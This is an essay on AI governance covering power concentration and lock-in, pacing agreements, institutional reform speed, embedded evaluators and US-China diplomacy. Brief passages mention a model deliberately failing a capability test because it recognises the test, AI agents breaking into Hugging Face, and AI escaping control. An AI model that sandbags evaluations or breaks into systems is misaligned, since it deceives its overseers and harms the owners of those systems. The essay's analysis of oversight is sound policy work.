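AI might remove several threats to a dictatorship's survival. AI systems don't age and can be copied, so a government run by them could keep following a ruler's instructions after his death. They could watch everyone at once and detect conspiracies early. If the winner had prevented anyone else from building superintelligence, no foreign power could step in. But each generation of AI would have to pass the same instructions to the next without error, so the alignment problem would recur with every generation for as long as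 the regime lasted.

Lock-in could also happen without a tyrant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the possibility that people avoid every catastrophe but develop AGI so carelessly that they fix their present values in place forever. If people in 1826 had permanently fixed a social order that seemed decent to them, it would have kept slavery.

Forethought proposes making the first arrangement temporary. The members of an AGI project would agree to renegotiate its rules after a set number of years, as governments did with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation they founded in 1964. They could then design something better, with advice from AGI itself. But Intelsat didn't give its members the power to conquer anyone. If one group in an AGI project has a decisive advantage when the deadline comes, the others can't hold it to the agreement, so a time limit only works if power is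 still divided among the members.

### Whether a merged project or a halt concentrates power too

One way to end the race is to have only one AGI project. Forethought would prefer the first project to belong to a coalition of democratic governments, so that if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Members would have fixed, weighted votes, because one vote per person would let a country seize control by rapidly creating digital citizens, and one vote per country would give small states far too much power.

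Forethought says the danger of an accidental world government favours merging the projects into a coalition, but it does not say this is the best plan overall. By its own reasoning, a coalition would be harder for the rest of the world to resist than a single country, so merging makes a decisive advantage more likely, though more people would share it. China and Russia would have little reason to be reassured by this. Forethought recognises that countries left outside might steal the AI, cut corners on safety or attack, and wants to offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Nobody has explained how a coalition with total military superiority could make such a promise credible.

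Its defence of leaving those countries out is also questionable. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one. That is a fair way to measure the variety of moral views in charge, but most of the roughly seven billion people left out would see it as an excuse.

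A moratorium can also concentrate power, both through the surveillance that Bostrom fears and by preserving the lead of the companies and governments that already have the strongest models. They could keep using those models while nobody else was allowed to catch up. If governments exempted their own military laboratories, the ban would in effect allow a few national projects to continue while everyone else had to stop.

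The table compares what would happen under each arrangement if the people in charge abused their power.

| Arrangement | Who holds power | Who can remove them before superintelligence | Who can remove them afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company wins the race | Its chief executive, founders and board | The board, or its own government | Nobody, unless the AI obeys someone else |
| One country's project wins | The head of government and a few officials | Voters, courts and the legislature | The same people, but only if the AI obeys the law |
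| Democracies merge their projects | Member governments | Voters, and the other members | The other members, if they share control of the AI |
| Governments enforce a halt | The inspectors and the governments behind them | The governments that pay and authorise them | Nobody has superintelligence while the halt holds |

Of the options compared here, a halt carries the least risk of absolute control, as long as it does nothing more than stop development. Its inspectors might become corrupt or intrusive, but they would depend on human staff, public money and the consent of governments with their own armies. People have removed such officials many times. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors around the world without having nuclear weapons of its own.

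The comparison changes if the body that enforces the halt also builds AGI. It would run the only remaining project and have the authority to shut down every competitor, which would amount to a pivotal act authorized by treaty. Voters and member governments could restrain it at first, but perhaps not once it had superintelligence. Governments that want to halt the race without giving anyone absolute control should keep the inspectors separate from any laboratory and should not exempt their own laboratories from the halt.

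## Whether institutions can change in the time a slowdown buys

Independent inspectors can restrain AI developers only if somebody has hired them and given them legal powers. A slowdown gives governments more time to do this, but it helps only if it lasts long enough and governments use the time.

Suppose a testing law takes three years to pass and put into effect. If dangerous AI is two years away, a one-year delay gives governments just enough time. If it is six months away, the same delay gives them only 18 months, which is too short. If it is ten years away, they have enough time without the delay. How much an extra year helps therefore depends on how much time there was to begin with, which nobody knows, and on how long the reform takes, which past cases can roughly show.

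### How long comparable reforms have taken

Five reforms matter most here: making companies report incidents, giving regulators their own experts, limiting who can command powerful AI, requiring tests of dangerous models, and making developers pay for the harm they cause. The table gives one comparable change for each.

| Reform | Comparable change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers | About 1 year from introduction to taking effect (January 2025 to January 2026) |
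| Regulators' expertise | Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models | About 1 year from first funding to first published results (April 2023 to May 2024) |
| Checks on who commands AI | The US law that made intelligence agencies get a court's approval for wiretaps inside the country | Nearly 4 years from the exposure of illegal spying (December 1974 to October 1978) |
| Testing duties | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Over 6½ years from proposal to planned application (April 2021 to December 2027) |
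| Liability | The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive | The European Commission gave up after nearly 2½ years (September 2022 to February 2025) |

A single case can't show how long the next reform of its kind will take, but the differences between kinds of reform are large and not very surprising. A duty to report incidents burdens companies little. Liability takes money from them, and checks on command take power from people who are well placed to resist.

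California took almost two years to enact SB 53, rather than one, if we count from the introduction of an earlier bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed that stronger bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 makes companies publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let anyone block a model.

On these precedents, a one-year delay might be enough to pass a reporting law and set up a small team of expert testers, at least where someone has already drafted the bill. Two years might be enough to set up a testing agency. Any two-year period also includes an election for the US House of Representatives, so voters could replace a majority that refused to act. Five years would leave time to establish liability rules and checks on who commands AI, and for courts to correct some of the first mistakes.

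The best precedent for a two-year reform is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei wants regulators to copy. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people. Congress passed the law creating the agency in August 1958, and it opened at the end of that year. But the agency built on a federal system that had been licensing pilots and aircraft since the 1920s.

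### Where the European Union lost time

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Many of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI that helps employers choose staff or controls part of a medical device. The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into products from August 2027. The new dates are December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the law firm COBALT.

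The EU had left two years for preparation and wasted much of that time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the rules, gives two main reasons. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance. The European Commission, which proposed the postponement, also cited a lack of guidance, for which it was partly to blame. It had missed its deadline of February 2, 2026, for explaining which systems count as high-risk, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported. This was its second missed deadline, and several countries had still not chosen anyone to enforce the rules.

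The legislators acted quickly. The Commission proposed the postponement on November 19, 2025, and it came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated it from a larger package to pass it in time. The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, just over a year after the Commission's proposal. Europe can evidently pass an AI law in eight months when a deadline is close. It was much slower at writing standards and appointing regulators, and a slowdown in AI development would not speed that up by itself.

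The postponement did not affect the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, a year after the Act came into force. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies, so nobody had to wait for 27 countries to appoint regulators. This is the more relevant precedent for frontier AI, because a frontier regulator would have only a handful of companies to supervise.

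When the EU postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for stand-alone systems, it also slowed its own rules rather than AI, which kept improving.

### How Washington moved faster, without a law

The US government acted much more quickly after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. According to The Next Web, the White House scrapped a planned executive order in May, after weeks of internal conflict, and dropped an earlier proposal for 90 days of mandatory testing. On June 2 Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework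 authorises a mandatory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its newest models. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out these steps and argues that together they amount to licensing, regardless of what the order says.

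The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had published much the same judgement on June 26, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). That judgement seems right, because a company that has just watched the government take a rival's best models off the market will probably treat a request as an order.

So Washington went from a shock to a working system in about four months, faster than any change in the table. It did so without asking Congress, and Just Security points out that the administration could lawfully require licences only under an existing or new statute. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, which imagines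 a president giving his own party's committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

This should worry defenders of gradual reform, because the government gained a power over AI companies without becoming subject to any new check. Conner accepts the power itself. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as the executive discloses what it has done, courts can review the decision and Congress can overrule it.

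Much of the American delay came before April. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, so there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", as PYMNTS reported. Khan worked for the rival party's administration and may be biased, but a government with few experts and no plan would be likely to improvise its system.

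The framework was also aimed at the wrong stage. Its 30 days of access come before a release, because the worry in April was about who would get hold of Mythos. But the models in that summer's break-ins were still in development or testing. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the law therefore has to cover development itself. When officials finished the framework in August, it had a large gap that people had hardly discussed in April.

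### Amodei on the mismatch of speeds

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought even the early steps governments were then taking were at least a year behind the technology.

Part of his explanation is that rules written before anyone understands a danger often target the wrong thing. Anthropic found this with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the policy. Laws are harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, so Anthropic at first supported laws that mainly require transparency: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These were meant partly to gather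 evidence for better laws later.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He proposed an early version of his November testing rules, under which the government could block the release of a dangerous model, as the FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft.

That proposal also soon became outdated. It didn't let the government block a model's training, a power that Amodei added in November. If one of the best-informed people in the industry had to widen his plan within six months, a legislature that takes three years will probably pass something out of date. One remedy is to legislate once and let an agency revise the details. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* illustrates the need for revision with a law that applies above a certain amount of computing power. As algorithms improve, models below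 the threshold become more capable, and a company can also train a model just below it and then improve the model with little extra computing. The regulator therefore needs to test what models can do and have the authority to update its criteria. This gives officials more discretion, so the courts must be able to stop them from abusing it.

Amodei's other proposals concern who commands AI. He wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with a judge or legal panel able to switch them off, and he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He would also give anyone facing government action a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. These reforms most directly address the danger of total control, but judging by the wiretap law, they could also be among the slowest. That is a reason to begin them first, although testing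 and incident reporting get most of the attention.

The sponsors of the three state laws agree that government is too slow. In the September statement that the New York State Assembly published, they asked the frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with outsiders verifying it, because AI was likely to outrun "the current speed of government action". They added that the framework would not replace state, federal or international measures. The admission is striking because these legislators had done the most to regulate frontier AI, and it makes pacing by companies look like a stopgap until laws are in place.

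### Reform without assuming superintelligence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that Amodei and many of his critics make the same mistake. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) sorts people by whether they take each of two things seriously: AI's power to transform society, and the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. Many heads of AI companies take only the first seriously, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. So do some of the industry's strongest opponents, who concentrate on slowing progress in AI's capabilities. Other people take only the second seriously, and defend existing professions and rules against any disruption.

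Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. They see institutions as a source of stability that still needs serious reform. They consider resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time" to shape what AI does, but object when the aim becomes preserving the status quo, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

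Their position has an advantage over Amodei's because it does not require anyone to predict what AI will do next. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, an earlier essay from the same blog, recalls that in 2021 Kokotajlo predicted AI's technical progress remarkably accurately but got its social effects largely wrong. If a forecaster can predict the technology that well and still misjudge its effects, basing a law on one forecast is risky. Preparing a hospital to keep working when its computers fail makes it safer whichever forecast is right.

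Regulatory reform could offset the delay that a slowdown would cause in getting new drugs to patients. Amodei reports that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process in the United States and Europe, and both he and Kapoor and colleagues ask how much of the testing computers could do instead. Suppose a one-year delay to AI gave regulators time to cut two years from that process. The first AI-designed drugs would then reach patients a year earlier than with no delay and no reform. They would arrive earlier still if regulators made the same changes without a delay, so this doesn't refute Bostrom. But slow institutions could equally be the cause of many of the deaths he attributes to slow AI.

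The argument about bottlenecks is weaker for the worst dangers. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before the system can help or harm its patients, and adoption takes years. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having to adopt them first. Slow adoption delays the harms that depend on ordinary use, but it offers little protection against an AI that escapes or a small group that uses one to seize power. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap may give institutions more time, but hacking is one of the tasks with checkable answers, on which AI does better.

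### If the dangerous period is shorter than three years

Some people who worry about AI think reform is hopeless because it would take too long. They argue that large institutional changes hardly ever take less than about three years, even with AI's help. AI may become able to cause a catastrophe less than three years after it becomes powerful enough to improve institutions greatly. If so, they say, reform is not a workable route to safety, and people should put their effort elsewhere.

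The bottom three rows of the table mostly support the three-year figure. But reformers can start before the dangerous period begins, and a half-finished reform can still help. A government with a reporting law and 50 good testers is better prepared than one with neither, even if it never gets a licensing agency. Reform also has no minimum waiting time. If a bill had a one-in-four chance of passing in any given year, its chance of having passed would be 25% after one year, 44% after two and 76% after five. The three-year figure is also a reason to favour pacing, because if the dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed, halving the speed would stretch it to three years.

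The reply that AI will make institutions faster is only partly right, because AI can help with research and drafting, but these are only part of the process. Suppose a regulation takes 24 months, half for research and drafting and half for consultation, hearings and votes. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the whole process still takes about 13 months. AI could have helped to write Europe's late standards, but a government that had not yet chosen an enforcement body would still have had to choose one itself.

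Governments are also slow to adopt AI. *The AI Adoption Gap* reports that private-sector job advertisements in the United States are four times more likely to be AI-related than public-sector ones, and that the gap is widening. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal use of AI had accelerated, but mostly in a handful of large agencies. A regulator with weak tools would be trying to supervise companies that use the world's best models in their own work.

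A bolder version of the reply came up in a debate over an essay by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, who argues that AI safety is an endless institutional struggle rather than a technical problem to be solved. He points out that nuclear weapons reliably do what their owners want and still endanger people. One reader answered that systems much smarter than people will transform institutions within a few decades, making most of today's difficulties with coordination obsolete. The reader may well be right about the distant future, but those systems will obey somebody, and today's institutions have to settle whom before the systems are powerful enough to make the question irrelevant.

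### Reform after a crisis

The other reply is that governments move quickly once something has gone badly wrong. In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. No law required safety tests, and officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938, about eight months later, Congress passed a law that required companies to show a new drug was safe before they sold it.

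Eight months is very fast for introducing a testing requirement, but legislators had been arguing about the bill since 1933, so the deaths prompted its passage rather than its drafting. The case therefore supports preparing laws that have no immediate chance of passing, and is a poor argument for waiting until after a disaster to start reform. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly wants mandatory incident reporting for AI, powers to investigate and a government able to respond, all "in place before the next major incident".

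AI may not cause a crisis of the right size to make institutions change. The break-ins of 2026 frightened the industry and led to new bills in Congress, but at the end of November Amodei was still asking for a federal law. A worse incident might get one passed, but the worst kind would leave nobody able to legislate.

### Whether delay without reform gains anything

A slowdown could help even if governments have no programme of reform to carry out in the meantime, though critics sometimes say it would gain nothing. Researchers could use the time to improve alignment and monitoring. Reforms already under way, such as Europe's standards, would get closer to completion before more powerful AI arrived. Society would also have longer to adjust to the AI it already has. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, describe each new technology as a shock that lasts until people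 learn to handle its harmful uses, and they think society has lost its ability to absorb such shocks consistently. If so, spacing the shocks further apart is useful even without a plan, though institutions would still have to absorb them.

The claim is much closer to the truth when applied to total control. If companies spent a two-year slowdown on alignment while governments did nothing, the risk of losing control of AI might fall, but the risk of a coup might rise, because plotters need an AI they can trust.

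Outsiders could tell fairly early whether governments were using the time. These would be good signs within the first year:

- The US government publishes its framework, and Congress gives it a legal basis that lets companies appeal to a court.
- Companies have to report serious incidents during development as well as after release, and officials can investigate them.
- Every EU country has named its enforcement bodies, and the missing standards appear well before December 2027.
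- Legislators begin work on who may command military and police AI, since that could take the longest.

Hiring would be another sign that a government plans to use the time, and it is easy to count. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their AI experiments went wrong. If each inspector could review one incident a day, 20,000 incidents would keep about 90 inspectors busy for a year. A government that announced a slowdown but hired only five inspectors could check only a small fraction of them.

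## Whether an agreed slowdown can be checked and kept

An agreement to slow down also has to set out what developers must limit, who measures it and what happens to anyone who exceeds the limit. The heads of the leading companies had settled none of this when they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht and Singer (2026) suggest several things the industry could limit. These include what models can do, how much computing power developers use, and how they divide their resources between running current models and building new ones.

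### What to limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to check because it is physical. Frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. The buildings that house them use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. Inspectors can count the chips and read the electricity meters without learning much about the models. But companies can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a meter doesn't show which, so inspectors would also need records of what the chips had been running.

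A fixed limit on computing power would also need regular tightening. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could stay within the limit and still train a model that would originally have needed nine times the limit.

A limit on what models can do addresses people's fears more directly. But evaluators can test a model only after it has been trained, so a developer may have broken the agreement before anyone can find out. Passing a test is also weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that fails to break into a server might succeed with better instructions, or it might have failed on purpose because it recognised the test.

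The share of research done by AI is the hardest to check, although it is the best guide to whether progress is about to speed up. Companies measure it differently. Anthropic reports how much of its code Claude writes, while OpenAI compares the workdays of its AI agents with those of its staff, and nobody can convert one figure into the other. A company could also lower its official share by having an employee approve every experiment that an AI designs. Evaluators would have to watch researchers at work to detect this. An American company might let an American non-profit do that, but it would be unlikely to let a Chinese inspector do the same.

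Amodei proposes a waiting period before a new model can work on AI research. This is simpler to check because evaluators mainly need two dates from the company's records, though they still have to decide which models count as new.

Some proposals don't require proof of what a developer intended. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test for. Under the draft, any work that exceeds the treaty's limits without permission from a new international body therefore counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes a breach much easier to prove, but it also gives that body a lot of power.

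### What follows a breach

The easiest penalty to impose on a company that breaks the agreement is for everyone else to stop slowing down. This requires no court or fine, and it gives a company that values the agreement a reason to keep it. But a false accusation would also end the agreement. If evaluators had a 5% chance each month of wrongly accusing each company, an agreement between three companies would have about a 16% chance of getting through a year without a false accusation.

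An agreement therefore needs a stage between an accusation and the agreement's collapse, such as a few weeks in which evaluators investigate and the company can correct any violation. National law can do better, because a regulator can block the offending model or fine its developer while the other companies keep to the agreed pace. No such regulator exists internationally, so the threat to resume racing would matter more in agreements between countries.

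### How quickly others must notice

A developer that secretly speeds up gains ground until its rivals notice. If the agreed pace is half speed and the rivals take four months to notice, it gains two months on them, which could be enough to take the lead. If they notice within two weeks, it gains only one week.

Fudenberg and Koh add this kind of delay to their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, and it responds to a breach by racing. If the risk of disaster is low enough, the companies can't keep pacing even if they detect breaches quickly. If the risk is high enough, they can keep pacing however long the delay. Between these extremes, they can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

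With the values from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5) and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of 0.09 units of time when the risk is 0.6, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but raising the risk by half makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. Companies that take the danger seriously can therefore manage with much worse monitoring.

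A rival that watches only public releases probably learns about Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models later than it used to, because both companies are holding those models back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove this delay.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that aren't sure whether their rival would ever stop. In one example, the risk of disaster is very high and each company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the outcome depends on how long a company takes, on average, to confirm that its rival has stopped:

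- If it takes more than about 2.3 years, waiting for proof is so dangerous that both companies can do best by stopping on an agreed date.
- If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, waiting is safe enough to be tempting. Each company waits for the other, and neither stops.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, a company can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

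The exact figures mean little outside the example, but the middle case is a worry for negotiators because moderately good monitoring can encourage each side to demand proof that the others have slowed down before it does so itself. Setting a fixed date for everyone to slow down would help only if no side could insist on seeing the others go first.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

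In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Those delays could weaken a future pacing agreement. If a report revealing a breach comes out two months late, rivals find out two months late, and the company keeps what it gained in the meantime. Some secrecy is justified, since a report on an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers. Evaluators could announce immediately whether a company was within the agreed limit and publish the details later, but they can't do so yet because the companies haven't agreed on a limit.

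Anthropic's comparison with banks slightly overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Even examiners with legal powers miss things. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives, although its main regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. Six people from METR can't follow everything at a frontier developer, so they need good records and staff willing to talk to them. Singer also warns that the science of verification is at an early stage, and that nobody yet knows which tools will work or be most useful.

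The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside checking to more companies. Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

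1. Internal controls on what its models can do and how well aligned they are, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The third layer is the most useful for an agreed slowdown, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems could later check its pace too. But the published terms set no penalty for ignoring an auditor and do not require anyone to tell rivals or the public what the auditor found. The companies accept only that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. Amodei calls the one-page accord only "a start", while Sacks praises the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's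 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Whether rivals may legally agree

American companies that agree on a pace may also face antitrust claims. When competitors jointly hold back a product, customers can lose the better or cheaper version that competition would have given them. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar public statements are fairly weak evidence of a secret deal, but a signed commitment to a common pace would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

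Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, since a company can let evaluators in or delay a model on its own, but a common limit requires other companies to agree.

AI companies with a broad antitrust exemption could use safety as an excuse to hold back a cheaper competitor. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, under an arrangement that was officially a joint research programme on the problem. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

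Antitrust guidance could specify which safety information companies may share, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing. Trump's signature on the accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to update their safety standards, doesn't stop them either. Legislation would work better, because companies that follow a limit Congress sets on the pace of development aren't colluding. A law would also bind a company that refused to join the accord. Leicht mentions an argument that the president could use antitrust law as a political weapon to stop the companies from coordinating.

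### China's answer

A law passed by Congress would not bind Chinese developers, and China rejected the September calls for a slowdown. Qi quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for AI development to be open and inclusive. Chinese experts in the same article accused the American companies of trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said that companies finding it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that none of them would slow down themselves.

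Some evidence supports the charge. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at just 2.7%. Amodei's requests for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on alleged distillation by Chinese companies also make it easier to believe.

But Ma's prediction has not held up well. OpenAI paused a second time within days of the article, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. Both interruptions were short, but they are hard to explain if the whole campaign was aimed at China.

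Singer thinks China's refusal reflects its rivalry with the United States and may not be permanent. China's position could change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. If so, helping Chinese researchers test for those risks might do more to bring about an agreement than another American open letter.

### What governments have put in writing

Less than two weeks after Guo's remarks, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that they also agreed on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Within days, Trump was rejecting calls to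 work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that none of the written statements released after the talks included this promise.

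On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

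The United States and China both endorsed an earlier declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries backed a call for secure and trustworthy AI at a summit in New Delhi in February, but made no concrete commitments. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke at the same summit about rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

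| Occasion in 2026 | Written terms or official accounts | Spoken claims |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February | A declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI | Kratsios's rejection of global governance |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September | An incident channel and a dialogue, in the White House account | Trump's refusal, days later, to work with China on AI safety |
| White House Accord, September | Four layers of controls and audits at American companies | Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" |
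| Paris Call, November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | None relevant here |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November | Human control of AI, in China's account | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions |

None of these terms limits how fast anyone may develop AI, but the incident channel is still worth having. If an AI from one country broke into systems in the other, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack. Regular use would also show each government whether the other reports incidents honestly, which would be useful to know before signing a more ambitious agreement.

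### Whether chip controls help or hurt

American export controls on chips affect both the size of the US lead over China and the chance of an agreement. Their defenders want to preserve a lead that the United States could use to work on safety, as in Amodei's January plan. If chips are China's main shortage, lifting the controls could shrink that lead quickly. Washington could also offer to ease the controls in return for inspections.

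Critics see the export controls as a cause of the distrust that makes an agreement so difficult. The controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, hide its data centres and treat any American safety proposal as a trick. Western suppliers can't count the chips China makes for itself, so over time the controls could make computing power harder to monitor.

The model with lead and enmity shows how both sides could be partly right. If controls lengthen the lead by half and leave enmity unchanged, the leader can be 50% safer. But if they lengthen the lead by a third and raise enmity by half, the leader becomes about 11% less safe. Nobody has measured either effect. The Stanford figure suggests that the controls have not preserved a large lead, but it is a poor measure of the lead because two AI models can get similar scores on a test that has become easy for both.

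Export controls on chips are more useful as part of a bargain than as a permanent policy. The United States could sell chips to China in instalments, releasing each one only if inspectors could see how Chinese developers were using the chips already delivered. China would want similar access to American data centres, which Washington has shown no sign of offering. China might also accept several instalments and then expel the inspectors, and the United States couldn't get the chips back. Smaller instalments would limit that loss but make the offer less attractive.

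### The missile treaty

In December 1987, American and Soviet leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched.

The inspectors checked missile stocks against lists each government had supplied, and visited former bases at short notice. They also lived beside one factory in each country for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed a machine to X-ray missiles leaving the factory. In March 1990, three missiles left without an X-ray during a dispute over the machine. The two governments negotiated a solution and kept the treaty.

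Those inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Inspectors had made cheating difficult while they were there, but they couldn't ensure that either government would continue to want the treaty.

The resident inspectors at Votkinsk are an encouraging precedent for embedded evaluators, and a large data centre is at least as hard to hide as a missile factory. But an AI agreement would be harder to check, for three reasons. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one proved a breach, whereas pacing allows training to continue, and inspectors would have to judge how much was too much. AI models, unlike missiles, can be copied, and a stolen or hidden one fits on a few hard drives. A limit on computing power can also become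 outdated within a year, while a missile's range stays the same for decades.

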